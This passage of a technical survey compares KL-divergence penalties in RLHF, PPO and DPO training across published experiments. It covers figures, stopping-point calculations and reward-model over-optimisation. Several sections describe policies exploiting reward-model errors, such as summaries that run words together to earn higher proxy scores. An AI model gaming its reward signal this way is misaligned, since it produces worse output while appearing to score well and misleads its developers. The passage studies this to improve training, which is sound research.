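At 100 nats, Anthropic's KL penalty is only 0.1 units of reward, compared with 0.9 and 0.7 for the final summarisation models. Anthropic's penalty coefficient was 50 times smaller, and the coefficients are comparable because both teams used reward scores on a log-odds scale. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

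Saying that the divergence was typically below 100 nats is much less informative than giving a measured value, because the usual divergence may have been far lower. Responses were limited to 32 tokens in the robustness experiments and 128 tokens elsewhere. At those lengths, 100 nats is 3.1 and 0.78 nats per token, respectively.

The reference policy was also of a different kind. Bai and colleagues did not fine-tune on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning. They started from models made by context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The procedure had three steps:

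1. They put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of other text, half of it from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.
2. They ran a 52-billion-parameter pretrained model on the result and recorded the probabilities of its 50 likeliest next tokens at each position.
3. They trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without seeing the sample conversations, using 350 million tokens and a KL divergence as the loss.

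Bai and colleagues considered this much more like simple prompting than like supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the OpenAI summarisation work, the reference model had already learned the task from examples, so the divergence includes only the changes made after that. At Anthropic, reinforcement learning probably had to make some of the changes that SFT makes elsewhere, and these add to the measured divergence.

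Part of the divergence may also come from less varied wording. The trained models' output had much lower entropy than the initial models' output. On a test of gender bias, the trained models behaved much like the initial models sampled at a temperature of about 0.6. Ziegler and colleagues had already lowered the temperature of their reference policy, so their figures leave out much of this change.

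The divergence again looks large compared with that of best-of-n sampling. Bai and colleagues found that their later models did about as well as best-of-64 sampling from the initial model, or better, though they call the comparison very rough. The usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives a divergence of 3.2 nats for best-of-64. They report 4.2 because they leave out the second term.

### Reward and the square root of the divergence

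Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

They explain this by considering a small change to the policy. Suppose training moves the policy a short distance ε in some direction. The divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so the start is its minimum, and near a minimum a smooth curve grows with the square of the distance. The divergence is then about aε² for some constant a. The initial policy was not trained for this reward, so there is no reason for it to sit at a maximum of the reward, and the gain is about bε. Substituting for ε gives

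gain ≈ (b/√a) × √KL.

In the refusal example, suppose each refusal earns one point. Raising the share of refusals from 50% to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1 points and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it from 50% to 70% increases the average reward by 0.2 points and produces a divergence of 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

Bai and colleagues took the regularity as a sign that most RLHF training stays within the range where this approximation holds. It can hold even at divergences of tens of nats, because small changes at each of 128 tokens can add up to such a total.

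The square-root pattern can also arise when the change is large. Suppose that the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), which raises the average reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread the same. Its divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²), so

gain = σ√(2 KL)

at any divergence, with no assumption that the policy has changed only slightly. Bai and colleagues themselves saw a similar pattern in the summarisation team's results for best-of-n, which changes the distribution drastically when n is large. A straight line on their plots is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stayed close to its starting point.

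The normal distribution is also an idealisation. At 50 nats, it implies an average reward ten standard deviations above the reference policy's, and real reward scores are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out. But its prediction that halving β should quadruple the divergence is fairly close, since in the summarisation runs the divergence rose fivefold.

Bai and colleagues conjectured that the relation could have several uses. It could predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. The lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a small model's training run might forecast a large one's. They also wondered whether the straight part of the curve marks the stage at which training concentrates the model on behaviour it already has, before it learns anything new. Their own argument makes this use doubtful, because any gradual change, including the slow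 learning of a new skill, would also produce a straight line.

The square-root relation also concerns the reward model's score, which is not the same as quality. To test the difference, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training was higher, which suggests that the policy had begun exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The square-root relation was clearest early in training.

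### The published figures side by side

The table lists the main divergences these researchers reported for policies trained on human preferences. It leaves out InstructGPT and the 2019 summarisation models because there is no figure for them. The per-token values are based on the maximum response length, so they are too low wherever responses were shorter.

OpenAI's main models fall between 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, although they differ in task, size and how the researchers set β. At that level, a typical token is 1.3 to 1.5 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. The narrow range does not show that RLHF naturally stops there, because Ziegler and colleagues chose their KL targets directly, and the summarisation models ranged from 3.8 to 250 nats as β changed.

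| Work and task | Model | Reference | β | Maximum length (tokens) | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive fiction | GPT-2, 774 million | Fine-tuned on books, temperature 0.7 | Adjusted in training | 24 | 6 (target) | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive fiction | GPT-2, 774 million | Fine-tuned on books, temperature 0.7 | Adjusted in training | 24 | 10 (target) | 0.42 |
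| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 1.3 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 48 | 18.0 | 0.38 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 6.7 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 48 | 14.0 | 0.29 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, over-optimised summaries | 1.3 billion | SFT model | Not listed | 48 | 250 | 5.2 |
| Bai and colleagues, dialogue | 13 million to 52 billion | Context-distilled model | 0.001 | 128 (32 in robustness tests) | Typically under 100 | Under 0.78 at 128 tokens |

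## What have open pipelines and model developers reported since 2023?

In 2024 and 2025, several research groups rebuilt the early RLHF experiments with open models and published some of the divergences. They mostly used the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues, whose final policies had reached 14 and 18 nats at β = 0.05. The later groups that gave figures used the same coefficient, but their divergences range from 14 to 85 nats.

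All of these are research models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, built on the open Pythia base models. Their figures show what divergence a given β can produce, but they can't be used as estimates for commercial assistants such as Llama, Gemini, Claude or GPT models. Anyone can measure the divergence between the SFT and final checkpoints if the developer releases both, but only the developer can measure it for a closed model.

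### PPO on the summarisation task

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's summarisation pipeline with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, fitted a reward model to about 93,000 comparisons, and ran PPO for a million summaries at β = 0.05. They trained each size with four random seeds. Summaries could have up to 53 tokens, which is equivalent to OpenAI's limit of 48 because Pythia's tokenizer splits the same text into slightly more tokens.

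They plotted the divergence of their PPO runs but gave figures for only two, both with the 1-billion-parameter model. These ended at about 50 and 85 nats, or 0.94 and 1.6 nats per token at the maximum length. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy had stopped at 18 nats with the same coefficient.

The summaries from these two runs beat the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

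PPO had nevertheless optimized the objective it was given. By exploiting the reward model, the two runs earned a higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty, which was about 2.5 units at 50 nats and 4.25 at 85. The reward model's scores must therefore have risen by more than that. On a log-odds scale, a rise of 2.5 corresponds to a predicted 92% chance that a new summary beats one from the SFT model.

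The smallest reward model also predicted preferences poorly. It agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the two larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. The gap was smaller against human labels, with 63% agreement for the smallest and 67% and 69% for the others. These runs show that β = 0.05 did not stop a small model from moving 50 nats from its reference policy when its reward model was weak, but they don't establish that 50 nats is too far for a summarisation model.

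Huang and colleagues released checkpoints and training logs for all twelve PPO runs, so readers can look up the divergences that the paper shows only in plots. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because it makes a model assign different probabilities to the same text on two passes. With dropout on, a policy could appear to diverge from an identical copy of itself.

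Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) report a fuller set of numbers in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on the same task with PPO, DPO and their own method, DR-PO. DR-PO works like PPO, except that during training the policy starts its summaries partway through a human-written one and finishes them itself. All three methods started from the same SFT model and used a coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts.

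| Method | KL from the SFT model (nats) | Reward model score | Preferred to human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | −0.51 | 31.6% |
| PPO | 16.3 ± 1.5 | 1.17 | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 1.52 | 70.2% |
| DPO | 37.3 ± 2.0 | Not given | 52.6% |

The PPO figure falls between OpenAI's 18 nats for a smaller model and 14 for a larger one. The agreement is closer than one might expect, given that Chang and colleagues used a different model family, a different reward model, and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train added matrices and leave the original weights unchanged.

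It may be partly luck. They list a sampling temperature of 0.1, and at that setting the model nearly always picks its most likely token. If they scored those samples with the models' ordinary probabilities, the figures probably overstate the divergence of the policy at temperature 1.

PPO and DR-PO diverged by almost the same amount, but DR-PO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 8 percentage points higher. In a further test with one seed, the researchers varied the share of summaries generated during training that began from human-written text. The divergence stayed between 14.3 and 16.7 nats with no clear trend, while the win rate rose from 60.7% at a share of 0% to 68.5% at 100%. Chang and colleagues note that small shares gave a higher reward at a lower KL than PPO, but at a share of 25% the divergence was only 0.3 nats lower than PPO's, well within the spread between PPO seeds.

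They also plot reward against divergence. Each point groups test posts on which the policy diverged by a similar amount, so the curve compares posts under a finished policy. It doesn't show how reward and divergence change as training continues or as β changes.

### How the coefficient limits PPO

A simple bound connects β to the divergence in PPO. If training has raised the penalised reward above its starting value, the gain in raw reward must exceed the penalty, so

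KL(π‖ρ) < gain in reward / β.

Chang and colleagues' PPO policy raised the reward model's score by 1.68, which implies a maximum KL divergence from the reference policy of about 34 nats. The actual divergence was about half that.

An early Anthropic result suggests why it might stop there. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If the gain is c√KL for some constant c, the penalised reward is c√KL − β KL, which is greatest where c/(2√KL) = β. At that point, the penalty β KL is half the gain. The penalty is 0.05 × 16.3 = 0.82 for the PPO policy, or 49% of the gain, and 0.84 for DR-PO, or 41%.

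The PPO run thus ended at about the divergence beyond which, under the square-root rule, the added penalty would outweigh the added reward. This is one data point, and the low sampling temperature makes the divergence uncertain, so the match can't show that the penalty halted the run.

A published β alone doesn't give even an upper limit on the KL divergence, because the limit also depends on how much the reward rose. If the policy can exploit the reward model, the reward can rise a lot, which allows a large divergence.

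Chang and colleagues prove a different limit for an idealised version of their algorithm, which holds whether or not the reward has improved. After t − 1 updates, the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is at most r(t − 1)/λ, where r is the largest possible reward and λ is the KL coefficient. With a maximum reward of 1 and a coefficient of 0.05, the limit after 100 updates is 2,000 nats per token. That is too high to be a useful limit on drift in practice, although the theorem is useful in their proof.

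### Why β does not fix the divergence in DPO

In theory, DPO and PPO should reach the same policy if they use the same β, reference and preference data. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, DPO moved 2.3 times as far from the SFT model as PPO and produced worse summaries.

DPO's implied reward, β ln(π/ρ), ranked the human-preferred summary higher in 65.9% of held-out comparisons, and the separate reward model did so in 66.2%. A policy can therefore diverge much further and still rank the data about as well, so ranking accuracy doesn't explain DPO's larger divergence in this experiment. Huang and colleagues, however, using the same β, found DPO's implied reward less accurate at all three model sizes.

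The explanation lies in the DPO loss. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, write Δ for the change in their log-odds since the reference:

Δ = ln[π(w)/ρ(w)] − ln[π(l)/ρ(l)].

The loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. If 73% of people preferred w and the data reflected that split, the loss would be lowest when βΔ is about 1, which at β = 0.05 means a Δ of about 20 nats.

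Preference datasets usually contain a single label for each pair, so the preference looks unanimous. The loss then has no minimum, because pushing the two responses further apart always lowers it. It falls from 0.31 at Δ = 20 to 0.13 at Δ = 40 and 0.007 at Δ = 100. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine how far apart the responses end up. A larger β makes the loss flatten out sooner, so the responses separate more slowly but still don't move back together.

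The loss also depends only on Δ, the difference between the two responses. Training can therefore make both of them a thousand times less likely without changing the loss, but the lost probability has to go to other responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible responses, two of which appear in the data and are each preferred in half of the comparisons.

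To put numbers on their example, let the reference give the first two responses a probability of 49.5% each and the third 1%.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | DPO loss | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 4.6 |

Both policies reach the lowest possible loss, whatever the value of β. Under PPO, policy B would receive a penalty of 4.6β for writing the third response and would need a higher reward to offset it. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss doesn't include the third response.

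Real preference data has the same gap on a much larger scale, because it includes only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three example sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all moved a large share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its size in language models, because the researchers deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data and the DPO results varied noisily between runs.

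IPO and SLiC replace the logistic loss with other functions of βΔ. IPO uses (βΔ − 1)², which is lowest at Δ = 1/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.05, and rises again above that. SLiC uses a loss that falls to zero at the same point and stays there. Both therefore remove the incentive to increase Δ forever, but neither controls what happens to responses outside the data.

### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

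Researchers often speak of a "KL budget", which Lambert describes as a distance from the initial model that training can use up. Rafailov and colleagues tested how DPO, IPO and SLiC perform as that budget grows. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They then trained each model separately with every method at seven values of β, making one pass over 92,000 preference pairs each time. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

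The win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data. They plot the divergences but don't state their range or the KL divergence at which the win rate peaks.

They report that in runs with a wide budget, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about 25% of the epoch. The win rate then fell while the divergence kept rising. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates at their batch size, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. They evaluated only a handful of checkpoints in each run, so the win rate could have peaked somewhat earlier or later.

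This pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on β to limit divergence in DPO. The coefficient was the same at the best checkpoint and at the end of the epoch, so stopping early limited the divergence in a way that β did not.

β still had an effect. All three methods showed a clear relation between β and the divergence at the end of training. The same β led to different divergences depending on the method and the model:

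- IPO generally ended at a lower divergence than DPO or SLiC and was less prone to over-optimisation, as its loss would suggest.
- The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost immediately.
- With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model kept the divergence well under control, and its win rate fell little or not at all.

The results for model size resemble those of Stiennon and colleagues, whose larger policy also moved less from its reference at the same β. The results are also consistent with the trouble Huang and colleagues had with their smallest model.

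Rafailov and colleagues then fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had proposed for ordinary RLHF:

R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL.

In the original work, R is the true reward, and a and b are constants that depend on the setting. For DPO and related methods, the researchers used GPT-4's win rate in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support the finding that win rate rises and then falls as √KL grows more strongly than they support this equation.

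The formula implies that R declines gradually after its peak, so a policy somewhat past the peak would lose little. R is greatest where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = a/b. At that second point, d is e times its value at the peak, so the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. If the best policy is at 10 nats, about 61% of the benefit would remain at 40 nats and none would remain at 74 nats.

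Response length complicates these comparisons. The researchers allowed responses of up to 512 tokens, far more than the 53 in the PPO experiments, and earlier work had found that DPO makes responses longer as training goes on. Longer responses can therefore explain part of a rise in divergence per response. When Rafailov and colleagues added a term that discouraged length, the relation between divergence and win rate changed, but over-optimisation remained.

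They also found that length explained more of the log-ratio between policy and reference in smaller models and in runs with a small KL budget. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones. If that is right, a tight KL penalty could make a policy's small change less useful, because more of that change would go into length.

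### Reading a divergence from a DPO log

DPO runs don't normally record KL(π‖ρ), but some of their logs contain a rough estimate of KL(ρ‖π). Training programs often log the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, which is β times the average of ln(π/ρ). If SFT trained the reference on those same responses, the responses should resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio is then approximately −KL(ρ‖π).

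A logged average of −1 at β = 0.05, for example, would suggest that KL(ρ‖π) is about 20 nats. The conversion fails if the preferred responses came from other models or from people whose writing the SFT model doesn't reproduce. The result also can't be used in place of the KL in a PPO log, which is KL(π‖ρ), because the two can differ greatly.

The relation explains why the implied rewards of preferred responses often fall during DPO, which might otherwise look like a fault. These rewards should fall as the policy diverges from the reference. Huang and colleagues saw implied rewards generally fall for both preferred and rejected summaries. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against this estimate and again found that it rose before it fell, so the improvement came with some loss of probability on the preferred responses.

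### Noise between runs

More recent work shows that the relation between reward and divergence is hard to trace with few runs. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, which trains the model to predict the penalised reward that will follow each token. The prediction is the KL coefficient times ln(π/ρ), plus an estimate for the text so far, so improving the prediction also changes the policy. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a default KL coefficient of 0.05.

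The researchers then varied the coefficient and plotted final reward against final divergence from the SFT model, but they give no numerical values for the divergences. Even after smoothing, reward did not rise steadily with divergence on either dataset, which they attribute to training noise. PPO and KLQ appeared to trade reward for divergence about equally well. However, computing costs limited the number of repeat runs, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference between the methods.

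GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient tested. The sample was only 32 prompts per dataset, each judged in both orders, and the error bars were wide. This is weaker evidence than the DR-PO result, but it also suggests that two policies with similar rewards and divergences can differ in quality.

These runs may not be comparable with the earlier ones on the same summarisation data, even at the coefficient they share, 0.05. Brown and colleagues trained for 75,000 responses at a learning rate of 0.000014, while Huang and colleagues trained for a million responses at 0.000003.

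### Comparison with the earlier figures

The papers also use different notation, which can mislead readers who compare them. Brown and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient. Chang and colleagues write λ for it in their theory and use β for the share of practice summaries that start from human-written text, so "β = 1.0" in their results refers to that share, not to a KL penalty.

The second is the treatment of negative estimates. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes RLHF code that replaces negative KL values with zero to keep training stable, as the earlier open project AlpacaFarm did. This can bias the estimate upwards. In the earlier refusal example, setting the k1 estimator's negative value for an answer to zero raises the average from the correct 0.37 nats to 0.53.

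The table uses the same columns as the table for 2019 to 2022 papers, and its per-token values again assume maximum-length responses. The PPO runs listed at β = 0.05 range from 0.31 to 1.6 nats per token, and the lower end matches OpenAI's results.

| Work and task | Model | Reference | β | Maximum length (tokens) | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, PPO, over-optimised run | Pythia, 1 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 53 | About 50 | 0.94 |
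| Huang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, PPO, over-optimised run | Pythia, 1 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 53 | About 85 | 1.6 |
| Chang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, PPO | Pythia, 2.8 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 53 | 16.3 | 0.31 |
| Chang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, DR-PO | Pythia, 2.8 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 53 | 16.8 | 0.32 |
| Chang and colleagues, Reddit summaries, DPO | Pythia, 2.8 billion | SFT model | 0.05 | 53 | 37.3 | 0.70 |
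| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries, DPO, IPO and SLiC | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | SFT model | Seven values | 512 | Plotted only | Not given |
| Brown and colleagues, Reddit summaries and dialogue, PPO and KLQ | Pythia, 1 billion | SFT model | 0.05 by default, then varied | Not listed | Plotted only | Not given |

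## Does the KL penalty bind in practice?

A KL penalty binds if removing or weakening it would change the policy that training produces. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL term to keep the policy near its reference. Including the penalty does not guarantee that it binds, because the coefficient can be so small, or the run so short, that training would have produced the same policy without it.

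Three tests help to tell:

- The size test compares the average penalty, β × KL, with the reward that training gained.
- The removal test repeats the training with β set to zero and compares the results.
- The stopping-point test works out the divergence at which the penalty would halt the policy, and checks whether training got that far.

Only the removal test applies the definition directly, but it requires a second training run. The other two tests can be done with figures from a single run, if the developers publish them.

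The stopping-point test is based on an idea from constrained optimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a suitable coefficient, the penalised objective is equivalent to maximising the reward within a fixed limit on the divergence. The policy stops moving when one more nat would raise the reward by exactly β. Until then, each additional nat raises the reward by more than β, so the penalty slows the policy but does not stop it.

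A KL penalty can keep a model closer to its reference without changing the quality of its responses. If the penalty were removed, the model might end up twice as far from the reference, but people might like its responses just as much. Whether the penalty binds therefore depends on whether researchers compared divergence or quality.

### The size of Anthropic's penalty

Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their divergences were typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. On their reward model's log-odds scale, a difference of 0.1 means a 52.5% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. They thought that the penalty probably had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They inferred this from the penalty's size, which is weaker evidence than a training run without it.

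The penalty was also small compared with any plausible gain in score. If training raised the score by only 1 unit, which corresponds to a 73% preference over the initial model, the penalty offset at most a tenth of that gain. In Chang and colleagues' PPO run on Reddit summaries, the penalty offset about half the gain.

A small average penalty doesn't quite prove that the penalty isn't binding, because it can act as a deterrent. If gibberish incurred a large penalty, the policy might never write any, and the average would stay low. But a coefficient of 0.001 is a weak deterrent. If the policy is certain of every token in a 128-token response and the reference gives each one a chance of one in a thousand, the divergence is 884 nats and the penalty is 0.88 units. If the reward model overrated such text by 0.9 units, equivalent to a 71% preference, the net reward would still favor writing it.

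### Where the penalty would stop training

Under the square-root rule, the penalised reward c√KL − β KL stops rising at

KL = (c / 2β)².

Here c is the reward gained over the first nat of KL divergence. Bai and colleagues show their slopes only in plots, so the table uses an illustrative c of 0.3. It also uses 0.42, calculated from the reward and divergence of Chang and colleagues' PPO run.

| β | Stopping point at c = 0.3 (nats) | Stopping point at c = 0.42 (nats) | Where developers used this β |
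|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22,500 | 44,100 | Anthropic's dialogue models |
| 0.02 | 56 | 110 | InstructGPT |
| 0.05 | 9 | 18 | OpenAI's final summarisation models |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.011 | Largest value tried for InstructGPT |

Reward scales differ between projects, so these are not predictions for the models named. If a developer triples the reward, c also triples and the stopping point rises ninefold.

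No real policy could reach 22,500 nats in 128 tokens, because it would have to average 176 nats per token by choosing tokens that the reference gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁶. The square-root rule would fail long before that, but the calculation still shows how far Anthropic's runs were from any point where the penalty could have stopped them. With c at 0.3 and a divergence of 100 nats, one more nat adds 0.015 to the reward and only 0.001 to the penalty. Those runs ended for other reasons, such as reaching the planned number of steps or, in some cases, instability, which led Bai and colleagues to cut runs short.

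OpenAI's summarisation policies give the opposite result. Three of them shared a reference and a reward model, so if the penalty stopped them, the formula should give the same c for each. It gives 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44 for β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. These are close to one another and to the 0.42 from Chang and colleagues, which comes from the reward gained rather than the stopping point. If the length of training had determined where the three policies stopped, they should have ended at similar divergences, but their divergences differed fivefold.

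The penalty very probably bound in those three runs, but c can differ between runs on the same task. The policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained against an earlier reward model, at β = 0.35, implies a c of 0.94.

### InstructGPT at β = 0 and β = 2

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with different KL coefficients (β), including zero, and had people rate them on a seven-point scale. Their default was β = 0.02, with training on 256,000 responses. Ratings were highest with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and were poor at both 0 and 2. These models also had the pretraining term in their objective, so that term did not make the KL penalty redundant.

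The poor ratings at the two ends of the β range have different explanations. At β = 2, the illustrative slope gives a stopping point of 0.006 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no behaviour's frequency can then change by more than about 5 percentage points, so people were in effect rating the SFT model. At β = 0, the likely cause is over-optimisation of the reward model, although ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a general loss of coherence.

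In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tried using the penalty to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. RLHF had lowered the models' scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension benchmarks. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the pretraining term, used the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. The reward fell sharply, but the benchmark scores never fully recovered. A large enough pretraining term did restore them.

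A policy held close to GPT-3 can still behave differently from it, probably because the penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, which were customers' requests. Training can change how a model answers questions about a passage while barely changing its divergence on those prompts. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

Some of the loss may also have come before reinforcement learning. With worked examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuAD, compared with 46.6 for an SFT model of the same size, 48.1 for the PPO model, and 58.3 for the PPO model with the pretraining term. The comparison is imperfect because PPO did not start from that SFT model. At 175 billion parameters, however, the SFT model scored about 4 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model without the pretraining term scored 18 points below.

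Ouyang and colleagues also doubled training to 512,000 responses, with the default penalty and the pretraining term in place. The small model started above GPT-3 on the two benchmarks and ended slightly below it. A coefficient of 0.02 evidently did not stop the model's behavior from changing on the benchmarks, though falling scores do not prove that the divergence on the training prompts was still rising.

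### A penalty equivalent to early stopping

The most careful test of the penalty in early RLHF is by Gao and colleagues, who studied how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human ratings at every step would have been too expensive, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and called it the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to 90% of those labels. They then trained policies with PPO on a proxy's scores and measured the gold score during training.

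Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL coefficients. At a given divergence from the reference policy, the gold score was the same regardless of the coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the score level off earlier, so they compared the penalty to early stopping.

The penalty did bind by the definition used here, because at the higher coefficients the divergence levelled off instead of continuing to rise. But it had no advantage over stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence. At a given divergence, penalised policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the proxy overstated their quality more than that of unpenalised policies. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in all their other experiments.

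*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the risks of using language models as predictors, adds two qualifications. Stopping a run at a chosen divergence is an implicit form of KL regularisation, so the experiment does not compare regularised with unregularised training. And if penalised policies earn more proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, the two must be different policies. Models with the same divergence and gold score can still behave differently on untested prompts.

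Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in their others because they had seen evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used the PPO defaults. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. Another reward model may share its errors, and if a policy exploits a shared error, the gold score will overstate the policy's quality.

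PPO also restrains the policy without any KL term. Each update compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, the objective stops rewarding further movement in the same direction. This acts as an implicit penalty on divergence from a recent policy. It slows the policy's movement but doesn't cap the total distance, so a policy can still end up anywhere after enough updates. Gao and colleagues note that it makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, but they could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

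### How divergence and true reward change during reinforcement learning

In the runs Gao and colleagues did without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so √KL rose at a nearly steady rate. The proxy score eventually rose roughly in line with √KL, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fitted the gold score with the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO, R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL. The same a worked for all sizes of proxy reward model, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A smaller b moves the peak to a higher KL. If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. If b then falls by a quarter, a/b becomes 4 and the peak moves to 403 nats. These ratios are only examples, but they show why a single KL limit is unlikely to be safe for all reward models.

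More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy moved less per step, consistent with the lower divergences of larger policies in the summarisation work. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

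Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it then reached a higher peak gold score.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new preference labels during training. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. This assumes that a and b stay the same between stages and that the distances add up. They did not test this estimate, but it suggests a better reward model could let a policy move further safely, which a tighter penalty cannot do.

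### Reward model size and the best coefficient

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested the KL penalty coefficient on a general assistant. Ivison, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model against two reward models, of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on the same dataset of GPT-4 preferences.

With the smaller reward model, average performance over eleven benchmarks dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, the best result came at a smaller β. The researchers chose 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.0325 for the larger. Weakening the penalty changed the outcome in both cases, but the harm began at a lower β with the better reward model, as the results of Gao and colleagues would predict.

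The best KL coefficient, β, also depended on the benchmark. At the lowest β that Ivison and colleagues plotted, the model got its highest score on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares two models' responses, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell. They suggest that the AlpacaEval 2 score rose because the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder against them also makes GPT-4 more likely to prefer the model's responses. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would conclude that the penalty was limiting the model's performance.

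Training time had similar effects. The researchers continued their best run for three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but the score on a test of following precise instructions peaked after about half a pass, and the mathematics score peaked after one. Factual knowledge hardly changed. In other experiments, training for more than one pass occasionally made the model collapse entirely, despite a fixed KL penalty throughout.

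### Training without the penalty under LoRA

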